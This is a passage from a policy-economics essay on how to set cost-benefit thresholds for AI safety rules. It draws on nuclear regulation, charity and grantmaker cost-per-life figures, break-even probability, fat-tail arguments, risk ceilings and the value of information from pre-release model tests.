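The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), a report commissioned by the British government, describes how the amount an operator must spend on safety depends on a plant's risk. At the basic safety level, the highest risk the regulator would normally accept for a new plant, an operator can refuse a measure only if it costs more than ten times its benefit. At the basic safety objective, the point below which inspectors stop pressing for more, the factor is one. An operator must therefore spend up to £10 million to remove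 £1 million worth of risk in the first case, and up to £1 million in the second.

The American value of a statistical life was $10.9 million for 2019. Multiplying it by the factor of ten gives $109 million, almost exactly Broughel and Viscusi's midpoint for the same year. At its strictest, the British rule would therefore make an American operator spend up to the point where, on their estimate, the spending caused as many deaths as it prevented.

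The taskforce mainly criticises the objective. For people outside a plant, the regulator started with a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death, which it considers broadly acceptable. It then assumed that radiation raises the risk of death by 5 per cent per sievert (the unit of dose), however small the dose. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.02 millisieverts a year, less than a hundredth of what the average person in Britain receives anyway. The objective is only meant to tell inspectors when to stop, but the taskforce found that operators and regulators treat it as a target. One reactor designer added expensive filters that cut the dose from emissions by a ten-thousandth of the legal limit.

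Delay also causes harm, which regulators can't weigh in individual decisions. The taskforce estimates that one reactor at Hinkley Point C, the plant under construction in Somerset, could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas. An AI regulator told to consider only the risks of a model would likewise ignore what the model's users lost while they waited.

The taskforce recommended replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. One factor would be whether a measure "might prevent a desirable activity from taking place", which would bring opportunity cost into the law. The taskforce also noted that judges disagree about the existing test, which Lord Mance of the Supreme Court called an "unjustified gloss" on the statute. The UK government accepted the recommendations in principle in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), but promised only to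 define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, aiming to finish by the end of 2026.

In September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that a think tank had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations for overhauling nuclear regulation, and that clarifications of the risk definitions were more than 90 days late. The regulator has published shorter guidance on some points. It expects to issue revised safety principles in December, according to *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future* (nuclear-news, 2026).

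### A price for each unit of radiation

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2022) values preventing one person-rem of radiation exposure at $5,200 in 2014 dollars. A person-rem is one rem received by one person, or a tenth of a rem received by each of ten people. The NRC got this figure by multiplying a value of a statistical life of $9.0 million by 5.8 in 10,000, the estimated chance that one rem causes a fatal cancer, and rounding the result. By this standard, shielding that prevents one person-rem is worth buying for $4,000 but not for $10,000. With the current value of a statistical life, the threshold would be about $8,200.

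The commission proposed a larger role for this price in July 2026. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the commission's draft rule would remove the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Below the annual limit of 5 rem, operators could use a cost calculation to show that further protection isn't reasonable, and the draft gives $5,200 as an example threshold. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls the proposal potentially the most significant revision of the standards since 1991. The proposal follows an order from President Trump to reconsider both the duty and the assumption that every dose carries some risk. The commission kept the assumption because it found no better model ready for use.

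The Nuclear Regulatory Commission argues that people have come to read "as low as reasonably achievable" as "as low as possible", and that this has brought large costs without matching gains in safety. It estimates that the rule would save the industry only about $9.5 million a year, though it says it couldn't quantify everything. The Union of Concerned Scientists said in a press release that the change has no technical basis. Edwin Lyman, who directs the group's work on nuclear power safety, warned in Fortune (2026) that some parts of the proposal could raise permitted doses. The commission wants to raise one limit on emissions from 10 to 25 millirem a year, which is still below the general public limit of 100.

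A price per person-rem works because doses are measurable and regulators assume that each rem carries the same risk. AI has no equivalent unit of risk. Computing power is easy to count, but no one knows how much risk an extra 10²⁴ operations of training adds, and the amount probably depends on what the model learns. If regulators find a measurable quantity that reliably tracks danger, they could set a price per unit of it. Until then, they have to estimate the risk reduction separately for each requirement.

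### What charities and grantmakers can buy

The charity evaluator GiveWell recommends programmes in poor countries that save a life for roughly $5,000. The American value of a statistical life is about 2,800 times as high. The $5,000 figure is a true opportunity cost for a donor choosing between AI safety and malaria, because a dollar given to one can't go to the other.

Grantmakers who fund work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) compare projects in a different unit, the cost of a small reduction in that risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that the weakest project a funder supports costs $500 million for each 0.01 percentage point of risk removed. A new project would have to reduce risk for less than that. With 8.2 billion people alive, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points prevents 820,000 expected deaths, so the funder's threshold is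 about $600 per death prevented, before counting future generations. Any real figure would rest on guesses about probabilities that nobody can check.

### Why the thresholds are so far apart

The table applies each threshold to an imaginary AI rule that costs $30 million for each expected death it prevents.

| Threshold | What the spending displaces | Value | Verdict on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
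| Value of a statistical life | Whatever the payers would have bought | $14.2 million per death | Reject |
| Income loss that costs a life | Private spending on health and safety | $108.5 million per death | Accept |
| Cap on total cost of federal rules | Other federal rules | Total cost below zero | Depends on which rules go |
| Gross disproportion | Not counted | 1 to 10 times the value of the risk removed | Accept only where the risk is high |
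| Price per person-rem | As for a statistical life | $5,200, or $9 million per death | Reject |
| Effective charities | Other gifts | $5,000 per death | Reject |
| Existential risk grants | The weakest grant | $600 per death (invented) | Reject |

The values run from hundreds of dollars to over a hundred million, and measurement error explains only a little of that range. Income explains most of the gap between charities and American regulators. Kniesner and Viscusi note that the value of a statistical life rises with income, so estimates for most other countries are lower than America's, and the charities work in places where cheap ways to save lives still lack funding. The regulators' figure is also the most that people would pay, while the charities' figure is what saving a life costs where it can be done cheaply, just as someone who would pay $50 for a bottle of water in the desert pays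 $1 for it in a shop.

The income-loss figure is high because it counts only the small part of lost income that people would have spent on staying alive. The grantmaker's figure is low because one successful project might protect everyone at once. The number of people protected also matters to a government. If the United States counted only its own 340 million people, reducing the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would prevent 34,000 expected deaths. If it valued preventing each death at $14.2 million, it should pay up to about $480 billion for that reduction, nearly a thousand times the funder's $500 million. The economist Charles Jones's estimates of how much to spend on AI risk start from the same kind of valuation.

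If the grantmaker's guess is anywhere near right, a gap that wide means governments should fund much more of this work. It doesn't mean they should reject every rule that costs more than the grantmaker's projects, because a developer that spent $5 million less on testing wouldn't give the money to GiveWell.

### Should governments ask what people would pay or what the money would do?

Broughel and Viscusi co-wrote two papers on how much lost income leads to one death, but they disagree about the value of a statistical life. Viscusi defends it in *Failing to Think Properly About the Value of a Statistical Life* (The Regulatory Review, 2020). Agencies once valued a death by lost earnings and medical costs, and this "cost of death" fell far short of what people would pay to reduce their own risks. Broughel thinks agencies now overvalue preventing deaths and waste money on extending the lives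 of older people.

They also disagree about investment. Broughel argues that if compliance spending displaces investment, the loss grows every year, and an agency that counts only the original outlay misses most of it. Displaced investment does matter, but growth alone doesn't make the loss larger in today's terms. An investment of $750 million that earns 7 per cent will be worth about $1.5 billion in ten years, and to someone who discounts the future at 7 per cent, that is worth $750 million today. The original outlay understates the loss only if the public cares more about the future than investors do, or if the investment would also have benefited people who hadn't paid for it. Both are plausible for AI research, so an appraiser could reasonably count a dollar of displaced research as more than a dollar.

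The threshold should depend on what the money would otherwise have bought, which depends on who pays. If a public testing centre has a fixed budget, the money would have paid for other tests, so the centre's own threshold, based on the value of those tests, should apply however much the public values safety. If a company pays and can raise more capital, the money would mostly have bought ordinary goods and services for investors and customers, so willingness to pay is a fair measure of what they lose.

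Many requirements use both kinds of resource. An appraiser can handle them in one calculation, by valuing the company's money at the value of a statistical life and the evaluators' time at what it would have achieved elsewhere:

**Net benefit = deaths prevented − (money cost ÷ $14.2 million) − (evaluator-weeks × deaths prevented per displaced week)**

The money cost has to leave out the evaluators' pay, or the calculation counts their time twice.

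Suppose the new test from the earlier example prevents 15 expected deaths, takes 30 evaluator-weeks and costs a developer another $28.4 million in computing power and staff. The money is equivalent to two deaths. If the evaluators make time by dropping the manipulation test, 12 more deaths are expected, and the requirement saves one life on balance. If they drop the monitoring test instead, 30 more deaths are expected, and the requirement leads to 17 more deaths than it prevents. The developer spends the same amount in both cases. A legislature that wants the better outcome can let the centre stop a required test when it adds a new one.

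## Benefits when the harm is a rare catastrophe

Most of the disasters behind AI safety rules have never happened, so an appraiser has no trial results or death registers to work from. The usual method is to multiply three guesses together:

**Expected benefit = reduction in probability × deaths in the event × value per life**

Suppose a law requires frontier developers to protect their trained models' files from theft, at an invented cost of $142 million a year for ten years, or $1.42 billion in total. Thieves might use a stolen model to make a biological weapon that kills a million people. If the law cuts the chance of that over the ten years from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent, it prevents 500 expected deaths. Valuing each prevented death at $14.2 million gives a benefit of $7.1 billion, or about $5.7 billion after costs, even though the law would almost certainly save nobody.

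### The break-even probability

Nobody knows that the reduction would be 0.05 percentage points. An appraiser can avoid guessing by working out how small the reduction could be before the rule stopped being worthwhile:

**Break-even probability = cost ÷ (deaths in the event × value per life)**

The theft rule costs as much as 100 statistical lives, so the break-even probability is 100 divided by the number of people the disaster would kill.

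| Deaths in the event | Smallest worthwhile reduction over ten years |
|---|---|
| 50 | None is large enough |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 340 million (every American) | 1 in 3.4 million |
| 8.2 billion (everyone) | 1 in 82 million |

Some American state bills set the threshold for catastrophic risk at 50 deaths. If those deaths were the only harm, the theft rule would cost too much even if it were certain to prevent them.

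The break-even probability is the reduction in risk a rule must achieve, which people easily mistake for the level of risk. If the chance of the million-death attack is 1 in 1,000, the theft rule has to remove a tenth of that risk to break even. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the rule would not break even even by eliminating the risk. The formula also leaves out displaced safety work unless the appraiser adds it. If the rule pulls specialists away from tests that would have prevented 60 expected deaths, its opportunity cost rises from 100 lives to 160, and every figure in the table rises by 60 per cent.

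American agencies already use this method. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guidance on appraising federal rules, tells agencies to run a "threshold" or "break-even" analysis when benefits they can't quantify are likely to be important. (This threshold is the break-even point and is unrelated to displaced benefits.) The Department of Homeland Security has used the method for security rules, because nobody can estimate the chance of a terrorist attack with any confidence. OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) replaced the 2003 version for a little over a year and kept a form of the method. Executive Order 14192 (White House, 2025) directed OMB to bring back the 2003 version.

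The short-lived revision came closer to dealing with catastrophes. In *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, a comment on the draft, Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023) welcomed a footnote that encouraged analysts to consider the costs of catastrophic risks for future generations. They wanted the text to cover existential threats of very low probability as well, and suggested not discounting irreversible harms at all. Discounting assumes that a resource kept today can be invested and grow, which makes no sense for something that is gone for good. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, a death in 20 years counts for about a quarter of a death today, so the break-even probability for a disaster that far off is almost four times as high as it would be without discounting.

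An advocate can make almost any rule pass a break-even analysis by assuming a bigger disaster. Raising the assumed toll from a million deaths to everyone on Earth makes the required reduction in risk 8,200 times smaller. People also struggle to distinguish a reduction of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 10 million, since both sound small. An appraiser should therefore specify the disaster, then describe how the rule would interrupt it, before calculating the break-even figure.

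### How much a whole country should spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applied expected value to the whole American economy. If a life is worth about $10 million, removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average yearly output of about $85,000 per person. People could spread the payment over time, because it protects about 40 remaining years of life. If the danger arrives once in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones suggests that spending 5 to 10 per cent of income a year could be appropriate.

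That is the value of removing the whole risk, but how much to spend depends on how much of the risk the money removes. Jones therefore modeled a person who divides income between consumption and protection against a single risk of extinction at the end of a fixed period. The person cares only about people alive today.

| Input | Central value | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
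| Share of that risk that money can ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

With the central values, optimal spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the chance of extinction from 1 to 0.67 per cent. Halving the initial risk cuts optimal spending to 8.3 per cent. Jones also ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn randomly from the ranges in the table. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP across these runs and was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of them.

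In a third of the runs, though, the best choice was to spend nothing. Jones gives an approximate test for this:

**Value of the first dollar ≈ share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes × years × value of the removable risk**

With the central inputs, the removable risk is worth 0.6 years of GDP, so the first dollar buys 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = $3 of safety. If money could remove only a tenth of the danger instead of half, the first dollar would buy 60 cents of safety and would not be worth spending. It would also not be worth spending if the initial chance of extinction were 0.1 per cent. So spending nothing can be right even for someone who thinks extinction would be terrible and fairly likely, if they also think nobody knows how to prevent it.

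One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, nearly 3,000 times the $100 million that a draft bill would give the government's AI testing centre. Even if Jones's estimate is a hundred times too high, there is room for a much larger public budget. The result doesn't justify any particular requirement, because the effect of spending is an assumption in the model. Nobody has estimated what share of the danger spending a year's GDP would remove, so the model uses a range of 0 to 99 per cent.

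*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises a different objection, that Jones assumes a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with people's) would harm them, without asking what incentives it would have to help them. If half of such systems would leave people alive and free, the central risk falls from 1 to 0.5 per cent and the best spending to 8.3 per cent. Jones also leaves out future generations, and counting one as large as today's raises the central spending figure to 29.5 per cent.

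### How much risk faster growth is worth

Jones assumes that people will build powerful AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting to get it. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. In one scenario, AI that takes over the economy either raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year or, if it is misaligned, kills everyone immediately.

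The answer depends mostly on risk aversion, a number that describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so there is always more to gain. Above 1, wellbeing approaches a ceiling, and no amount of wealth makes up for a sizeable chance of death. The second column below gives the highest risk that Growiec and Prettner's calculation accepts, at a discount rate of 3 per cent. (Their text gives 0.0028 per cent for the middle row, but the probability in their table is 0.0028, or 0.28 per cent.)

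| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk, as published | If people consume 50 times the bare minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.1% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which most studies of individuals support, and conclude that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies large investments in safety.

The last column changes one input, the level of consumption at which life is only just worth living. The published figures fit a present-day level about 47,000 times higher, which would put the minimum at $1 a year for someone who consumes $47,000. If the minimum is nearer $1,000 a year and people consume $50,000, the acceptable risk at a risk aversion of 1.5 rises about thirtyfold. The published version gives a lower figure because it puts people very close to the point where more consumption can't improve their lives, so faster growth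 is worth almost nothing to them. The broad conclusion still holds, since 8.8 per cent is below many experts' estimates of the danger, but a regulator couldn't take a risk limit straight from this model.

In an earlier paper, *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that a greater threat of extinction gives people less reason to invest in avoiding it, because people who think the world may end soon become impatient and the benefits of prevention lie in the future. In Jones's model, by contrast, optimal spending on prevention rises from 8.3 to 23.2 per cent of GDP as the risk rises from 0.5 to 2 per cent. That risk occurs once, and spending can reduce it. A risk that continues every year whatever anyone does works like a discount rate. For example, a yearly 1 per cent chance of extinction takes about a quarter off the value of a benefit 30 years away. Governments sometimes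 discount for such risks deliberately. Winter and colleagues point out that the British Treasury's discount rate includes an allowance for catastrophic risk. An appraiser should exclude from that allowance any risk that the rule being appraised reduces, because otherwise that risk will make the rule look less valuable.

### When experts disagree a thousandfold

Estimates of the risk from AI differ far more than estimates of the NHS threshold do. Growiec and Prettner reproduce a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. In it, the AI researcher Yann LeCun puts the risk below 0.01 per cent, and a panel of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, puts it at 0.38 per cent. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, put it at 20 and 50 per cent respectively, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk,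 puts it above 95 per cent.

The combined figure for these five estimates depends on the method used. The plain average is about 33 per cent, the median is 20 per cent, and the geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about 3 per cent. The plain average suits an appraiser who thinks each person equally likely to be right, but the highest estimates influence it most. The five people also didn't answer the same question, since some had extinction in mind and others included a permanent loss of control.

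How much this matters depends on what the requirement costs. Suppose the theft rule removes one-thousandth of the chance of extinction over ten years. If the government counts only American deaths, the rule is worthwhile when that chance is above about 0.03 per cent. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent, spread evenly over the rest of the century, is about 0.05 per cent a decade. The rule narrowly passes on that estimate, fails on LeCun's, and passes easily on Bengio's, Hinton's and Yudkowsky's.

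Now suppose that another requirement costs 100 times as much and removes the same amount of risk. It is worth its cost only if the chance of extinction over the decade is at least about 3 per cent, so it fails on the superforecasters' estimate but still passes on Hinton's. Disagreement between experts is therefore a stronger reason to doubt an expensive rule than a cheap one. An appraiser can show this by publishing the probability at which the decision changes, along with a list of the experts whose estimates are higher.

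### Fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that expected value can break down completely. His argument, known as the dismal theorem, concerns "fat tails", in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as they get worse. Fat tails arise when people estimate how variable something is from limited evidence, because they can't rule out that it is much more variable than they have seen.

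For someone with a risk aversion of 2, an extra dollar becomes 100 times as valuable each time consumption falls to a tenth of its previous level. If each fall is 1,000 times less likely than the one before, worse cases add less and less to the expected value of setting aside a dollar for the future. But if each is only ten times less likely, every step adds ten times more than the last, so the expected value grows without limit and is infinite. In Weitzman's case, the probabilities fall even more slowly.

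William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption falls towards zero. People don't behave as if the second condition were true. They drive to work and cross the road for small gains, which they would never do if any chance of losing everything were infinitely bad. Weitzman accepted that some limit was needed and proposed one based on the value of a statistical life, but warned that the answer would then depend heavily on where the limit was set.

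If a safety requirement's benefit is infinite, it passes a cost-benefit test at any cost. The theft rule would pass whether it cost $1.42 billion or $1.42 trillion. So would a proposal to delay all AI research for a century, or one to speed it up if AI might prevent some other disaster with a fat tail. Limiting the possible loss makes it possible to compare costs and benefits again. For example, the deaths of all 340 million Americans, valued at $14.2 million each, would be a loss of about $4.8 quadrillion.

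A milder version of Weitzman's point still holds, and appraisers can use it. Suppose the chance of a disaster that kills at least a given number of people falls in proportion to that number, so that one killing at least a million is a hundred times less likely than one killing at least 10,000. Each tenfold range of death tolls then contributes about the same number of expected deaths. An appraiser who considers disasters of 10,000 to a million deaths, and ignores anything larger as far-fetched, leaves out about two-thirds of the expected total. If very large disasters might be this likely, an appraisal needs at least one scenario at the extreme end, with its own probability.

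### Costs large enough to make people poorer

The value of a statistical life becomes misleading when a requirement takes a noticeable share of national income, because each remaining dollar matters more to people as they become poorer. In Jones's model, a simple approximation that ignores this effect puts the best level of spending at 40 per cent of GDP, while the full calculation puts it at 15.8 per cent. The gap is smaller when the best level is lower. The approximation gives about 10 per cent when the full calculation gives 8.3 per cent.

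The theft rule costs about 0.0005 per cent of American GDP a year, so it doesn't need this correction. A long halt might need it, because Gan's strictest policy leaves customers without AI services for 30 months.

Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck found a related trap in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015). A country faces several possible catastrophes at once, and an agency that appraises each one separately can approve a set of policies that is worse than a shorter list. The benefits of removing different dangers add up, but the costs compound, because each policy takes its share from people whom the others have already made poorer. They turn this into a rule. For each catastrophe, the appraiser converts the share of consumption that people would give up to avoid it, and the share that avoiding it costs, into changes in wellbeing. The best set of policies then has the highest value of:

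The formula is (1 + sum of the benefits) ÷ [(1 + cost of policy 1) × (1 + cost of policy 2) × …].

Suppose there are three equally serious dangers, and people would give up 30 per cent of their consumption to remove any one of them. Removing each one costs 20 per cent of consumption, so each policy is easily worthwhile when considered alone. With a risk aversion of 2, each benefit is 0.43 and each cost is 0.25 in utility terms.

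| Dangers removed | Benefits | Costs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 1.43 | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| Two | 1.86 | 1.56 | 1.19 |
| Three | 2.29 | 1.95 | 1.17 |

The country should remove two of the dangers and accept the third, even though all three are equally bad and cost the same to remove. If the shares were a hundred times smaller, at 0.3 and 0.2 per cent, it could remove more than 150 such dangers before it should leave one in place. Appraising each measure separately is therefore safe for audits or security rules, but not when AI safety, pandemic defence and climate policy each take up several per cent of national income, as AI safety would on Jones's figures.

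Protecting people from AI is also worth a little less if an asteroid or a war may kill them anyway. Jones thinks this has little effect on the results as long as those other risks are small.

### What the NHS pays for an antibiotic in reserve

Health appraisers have faced a version of this problem with antibiotics. Bacteria become resistant to widely used drugs, so doctors reserve a new antibiotic for infections that nothing else can treat. It then sells very little, and a company paid by the dose has little reason to develop it. But the public benefits from having the drug ready in case resistant infections surge. Economists call this benefit insurance value. A testing centre with spare staff for an emergency, or a practised way of shutting down a dangerous model, would have the same kind of value.

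In 2019, NICE and NHS England started a trial of subscription payments, in which the NHS pays a fixed fee however much of the drug it uses. They chose two antibiotics, cefiderocol and ceftazidime–avibactam. According to NICE, no health technology assessment (HTA) body had tried to estimate the full value of an antibiotic in this way before.

*Assessing the Value of New Antimicrobials* (Woods, Kearns and Schmitt, 2025) describes how the academics in the trial estimated each drug's net benefit across England over 20 years, at a threshold of £20,000 per QALY. They left out the drug's price because the purpose was to work out what the NHS should pay for it.

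The team accounted for insurance value by forecasting the number of resistant infections. They made projections from laboratory records, assuming either that recent growth would continue or that it would fade, and ran further versions with faster and slower growth. A drug is worth more in the versions where resistance spreads, and averaging over all of them gives that possibility some weight. Woods and colleagues think this probably captured only part of the insurance value. Reliable antibiotics also allow surgeons and cancer doctors to go ahead with risky treatments, but the team left this benefit out because they had no evidence for it.

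Changing only the forecasts raised the estimate for cefiderocol from about 900 QALYs to 3,600. The benefits were modest because most resistant infections still respond to some older, more toxic drug, and the patients tend to be old and already very ill. Under the assumptions NICE's committee preferred, which included some patients who couldn't take the toxic drugs, cefiderocol was worth about 5,400 QALYs and ceftazidime–avibactam about 3,700.

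The committee then raised these figures to 16,200 and 8,800 because it believed the model had undercounted patients and missed benefits, including insurance against a catastrophic rise in resistance. Woods and colleagues call the increase a subjective judgement. They also object that some of the benefits the committee cited were already in the model, so the committee may have counted them twice. NICE never published a separate figure for insurance value.

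The contracts for ceftazidime–avibactam and cefiderocol began in July 2022. According to NICE, they last three years and can be extended to ten. BioPharma Dive reported a fee of £10 million "over 10 years". That could mean the total, but a yearly fee is more likely, since £10 million in total would be a weak incentive to develop a drug. If the fee is yearly, a full ten-year contract costs the NHS £100 million and displaces 5,000 QALYs. The table compares that loss with half of each drug's 20-year benefit.

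| Drug | QALYs gained in ten years, modelled | QALYs gained in ten years, after the committee's increase | QALYs displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cefiderocol | 2,700 | 8,100 | 5,000 |
| Ceftazidime–avibactam | 1,850 | 4,400 | 5,000 |

The comparison is rough, because the benefits should grow if resistance does. Still, cefiderocol looks like poor value on the modelled figure and good value on the committee's, and the difference comes from a judgement that nobody can check. NICE and NHS England have since moved to a system of points for clinical features. Woods and colleagues doubt that this is better, because points for novelty or unmet need don't correspond to any amount of health.

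The same thing could easily happen in an AI appraisal. A panel that has modelled three kinds of misuse may suspect that the real danger is one nobody thought of, and double the total. The panel may well be right, but others could check its judgment if it instead added the unforeseen danger as a scenario, with a stated probability and number of deaths, before calculating the total.

### Rules that ignore probability

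If the probabilities are this unreliable, an appraiser might prefer a method that doesn't use them. The two best known are maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between how an option turns out and how the best option would have turned out in the same circumstances. The table compares the theft rule with doing nothing and with a one-year pause in AI development, using invented losses in billions of dollars.

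| Option | Loss if the models are safe | Loss if they are dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 700 |
| Theft rule | 1.4 | 400 | 100 |
| One-year pause | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Maximin favors the pause because the worst loss from pausing is only $300 billion. It would still favor the pause if the models had a one-in-a-billion chance of being dangerous, which is hard to defend. It also can't rank options that all leave some chance of extinction, because their worst outcomes are the same. Under maximin, a rule that halves the risk is therefore no better than no rule.

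Minimax regret selects the theft rule, which seems more sensible. But if losses from the disaster are ten times as large, at $10 trillion, or $4 trillion under the theft rule, the theft rule's largest regret rises to $3.7 trillion and minimax regret selects the pause instead. The choice therefore depends on the assumed size of the worst case, regardless of its probability.

Expected value does better here. With the losses in the table, the theft rule is the best option whenever the chance that the models are dangerous is between about 0.2 and 75 per cent. With the larger disaster, the range is about 0.02 to 7.5 per cent. People who disagree about the probability can still agree on an option if all their estimates fall inside its range.

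### A ceiling with a threshold below it

British safety regulators combine a risk ceiling, which applies whatever the cost, with a test of cost. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, divides risks into three zones. A yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally intolerable. Regulators mostly do not act on risks below 1 in a million. The gross disproportion test applies to risks in between. For a single accident that kills 50 people or more, the regulator proposed treating a yearly chance above 1 in 5,000 as intolerable.

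An AI regulator could adopt the same 1-in-5,000 limit for an AI disaster that kills 50 people. A developer whose models carry a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 would then have to cut that risk by four-fifths or stop. A developer at 1 in 10,000 would already be under the limit, so a further safety measure would only have to pass the ordinary net benefit test.

The AI Futures Project's example limit of 1 per cent per company per month adds up to about 11 per cent a year for one company. That is more than 500 times the British limit for an accident that kills 50 people at a site such as a chemical plant. The group proposed its limit for a period when it thinks the danger could be much higher than that, in which case the cap would be an improvement.

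An economist will point out that the ceiling creates a cliff, because preventing a death is worth any amount of money just above it but only $14.2 million just below it. The sliding factor that British nuclear regulators use, from ten down to one, softens the cliff. A critic of cost-benefit analysis will say that the ceiling already reflects an unstated judgement about cost, since nobody sets it at zero. That is correct, and an appraiser can make the judgement explicit by calculating the price per death prevented. If meeting the ceiling costs $10 billion and prevents 100 expected deaths, the implied price is $100 million a death. That is close to $108.5 million, the level at which Broughel and Viscusi estimate that the lost income causes as many deaths as the spending prevents.

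Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) shows that a fixed limit works better than a price when harm rises steeply beyond some point, and that a price works better when each extra unit does about the same harm. Expected deaths rise in proportion to the probability of a disaster, so an extra percentage point of risk is as bad at 5 per cent as at 1 per cent. This favours an opportunity cost threshold, which works like a price, over a ceiling on risk. The case for a ceiling rests more on the developer's incentives when it does the calculation. A developer gains from releasing a model and bears almost none of the loss if it kills people, and it can usually find a plausible probability that makes the benefits look larger than the risk. Under a ceiling it can argue only about the probability, but under a threshold it can also argue about the benefits and the value of a life.

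Gan adds that a ceiling fixes the danger, so the length of the delay depends on how well safety research goes, while fixed shares of computing power set the dates and let the danger vary.

The ceiling still depends on the probability of extinction, the number experts dispute most. If the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is spread evenly over the rest of the century, the yearly chance of extinction is about 1 in 20,000, and the British limit wouldn't stop anyone. With Hinton's 50 per cent, it is about 1 in 150, more than 30 times the limit, and frontier development would have to stop. The theft rule passes with either estimate.

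## Requirements to test models before release

Testing a model does not change it, so unlike protecting the model's files from theft, a test reduces harm only if someone makes a different decision after seeing the result. The benefit of a test is its value of information, the expected gain from deciding after learning something instead of before. Health economists have used value-of-information analysis since the 1990s to judge whether a further trial is worth its cost before a health service commits to a drug.

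### What a test result is worth

Suppose a new model has a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model costs the public $50 billion, and holding back any model, safe or dangerous, costs $3 billion. (All the figures are invented.) Without a test, a regulator should let the developer release the model, because the expected loss from release is 2 per cent of $50 billion, or $1 billion, which is less than the $3 billion cost of holding it back.

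A perfect test would lead the regulator to hold back only the dangerous 2 per cent, at an average cost of $0.06 billion per model tested. The expected loss falls from $1 billion to $0.06 billion, so the test is worth $0.94 billion. Real tests miss some dangerous models and flag some safe ones, and the value depends on both errors:

**Value of test = (chance dangerous × share caught × $47 billion) − (chance safe × share wrongly flagged × $3 billion)**

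Catching a dangerous model saves $47 billion, which is the cost of the disaster minus the $3 billion cost of holding the model back. A test that catches 70 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones is worth roughly $0.36 billion, or about $0.66 billion from catching dangerous models minus $0.29 billion from holding back safe ones.

If a test has the same false alarm rate but catches only 20 per cent of dangerous models, the formula gives a loss of about $0.1 billion. The regulator can avoid that loss by ignoring the result, so the test is worth nothing. A flagged model has about a 4 per cent chance of being dangerous, so releasing it has an expected loss of about $2 billion, which is less than the $3 billion lost by holding it back. If a law required developers to hold back every flagged model, using this test would be worse than having no test.

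With these costs, holding a model back makes sense only if the chance that it is dangerous is above 6 per cent. A test that wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe models must catch more than 31 per cent of dangerous ones before a flag justifies holding a model back. Each additional percentage point of dangerous models caught is worth $9.4 million, while each additional percentage point of safe models flagged costs $29.4 million. Evaluators who focus only on catching more dangerous models could therefore easily make their test less valuable by increasing false alarms.

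The value also depends on what people believed beforehand. The table keeps the better test and changes only the starting chance of danger.

| Chance the model is dangerous | Best choice without a test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Release | Nothing |
| 2% | Release | $0.36 billion |
| 6% | Either | $1.69 billion |
| 10% | Hold back | $1.02 billion |
| 20% | Hold back | Nothing |

Below about 0.9 per cent, the regulator should release the model even after a bad result, and above about 16 per cent, it should not release the model even after a good one. People at both extremes can therefore agree that the test is pointless but disagree about whether to release the model.

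*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) shows the same limit in computer predictions about chemicals and materials. Predictions about one property of materials were wrong about 20 per cent of the time, and gathering more evidence on the uncertain cases was worthwhile if it cost less than about 21 per cent of the loss from a wrong decision. Predictions about toxicity were wrong only about 1 per cent of the time, so the limit fell to 1.2 per cent of the loss. A frontier model in the example is closer to the toxicity case, but a wrong decision about it costs so much that 2 per cent of the loss is still $1 billion.

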